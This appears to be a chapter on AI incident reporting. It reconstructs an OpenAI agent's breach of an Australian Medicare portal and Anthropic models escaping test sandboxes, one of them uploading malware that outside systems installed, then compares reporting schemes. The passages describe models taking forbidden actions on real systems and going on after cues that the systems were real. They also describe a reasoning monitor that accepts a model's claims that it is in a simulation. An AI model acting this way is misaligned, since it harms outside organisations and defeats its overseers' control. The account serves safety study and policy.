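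Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the disclosure from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
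| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been told | 92 |

The first report was also partly wrong. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI notified two of the other three agencies only on 18 and 24 September.

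OpenAI required the model to use public information. But in a training run with live internet access, it relied on the model to stay within that limit even when the public information was hard to find. OpenAI also apparently had no adequate requirement for disclosure, such as a deadline and a named contact in each government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It has since tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring, and it is setting up a taskforce of outside experts to propose reporting rules.

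On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that don't rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor.

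### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

OpenAI found the Australian incidents while reviewing old training and test runs after another breach in July at the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI disclosed that breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which software selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. This search found no other incident as serious.

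All four incidents occurred in exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported in July that neither it nor the partner that built the exercises had known this. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

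The obvious failed assumption was that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence. At first it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later decided that this judgement had given too much weight to what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

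Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments much like the reproduction step for the assistant. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models were given. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 generally continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better warning might therefore have been enough for Opus 4.7, but probably not for Mythos 5.

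The untested requirement was that a model should stop when a task has no permitted solution and the systems it can reach may be real. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with both features. It has now added such tests, and they show that the problem remains. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on real systems.

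Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers should verify before each test that the environment is sealed, and a monitor should be able to stop a run. Testers should also tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence only described the test environment, so once it turned out to be false, it gave the models no instruction to follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently.

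### What the reporting schemes cover

Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring AI systems. Two laws now require some incident reports, and older voluntary schemes also exist.

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National authorities |
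| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models. The public may also report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, with anonymised yearly summaries for the public |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm linked to an AI system | None | Everyone |
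| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others | Unsafe situations that did not end in an accident | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | NASA staff, then everyone once they have removed the names |

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both laws, because nobody was hurt and the agent was a research model that OpenAI had not put on the European market. The sisters' case would not count under the AI Act either, because the baby was well. But if the assistant is a medical device, Europe's older device rules govern reports of harm to health, and they also cover malfunctions that might have led to death or serious harm. Article 73, like the Act's monitoring duty, will have little effect before December 2027.

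Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Developers should find this rule easier to follow if they save a copy of the system before changing anything.

Public databases cover more kinds of event, but most entries in the AI Incident Database come from news reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about a charity's phone service in Yoruba, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often each kind of system fails.

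Aviation has learned most from near misses. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an unclear instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator started a reporting scheme in 1975, but crews were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports.

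### Mandatory, confidential or public

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that companies often have good reasons to stay silent. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after documenting the breach. But a reporting deadline starts only when someone discovers the incident, and most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed the breach. Under a 15-day rule, the agency would have heard by 27 August, 69 days after the breach instead of 83.

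A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches has nothing to report. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept searching. Heavy penalties could make this problem worse. The Australian review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, which might push companies to search harder or lead their lawyers to advise staff not to write things down. A reporting law would work better if it also required companies to search their records.

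Confidentiality helps most when the person who knows about a failure is afraid of the consequences. A nurse who approved one of the assistant's bad drafts may keep quiet if she expects to lose her job. Aviation's protection is designed for people in her position, but it fits an AI company less well, since the company usually decides whether to report and mainly fears for its reputation and sales. Confidential reports also leave the affected women uninformed unless someone tells them separately.

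The Anthropic case is good evidence for publishing incident reports. Anthropic's staff searched their old tests because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident. A confidential report to a Californian office might never have reached them. But a published report can expose a weakness that attackers could use, or identify a woman who has hidden her pregnancy. Publication can also make the companies that search most thoroughly look the most dangerous.

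Much of the benefit of publicizing an incident doesn't require the private details. The developer could publish one sentence saying that an assistant which remembers conversations by phone number can mistake one woman for another when they share a phone. Other charities would know what to check, and nobody could identify the sisters. The authorities could receive the full record in confidence. Protection from penalties will probably bring in more reports of near misses than a legal duty to report them would, because outsiders can rarely tell that one has happened.

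### What repairs leave behind

Each repair deals with a failure that has already occurred. Suppose the assistant's 20 misses a month come from 100 different faults, each equally likely to cause a miss. If 1 miss in 20 is reported, the developer hears of about one a month. Even if she repairs every reported fault perfectly, about nine-tenths of the original faults will remain after a year, and updates to the model will have added others.

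A repair can cause new failures, as the question about weeks of pregnancy nearly did. Changes can also interact. OpenAI's early explanation of the GPT-4o incident was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may together have made the model flatter people.

New safeguards may fail on the case that prompted them. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has published the transcript for others to study. But future models may be trained on it, and they might then recognise a test based on it and behave better there than elsewhere.

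The developer can learn more from an incident by looking for other places where the same assumption could do harm. The assumption that each phone number belongs to one woman affects follow-up calls as well as the assistant's memory. When a midwife confirms a missed danger sign, a nurse phones the number in the log. If the woman's husband answers and doesn't know about the pregnancy, the nurse needs to know what she may say to him.
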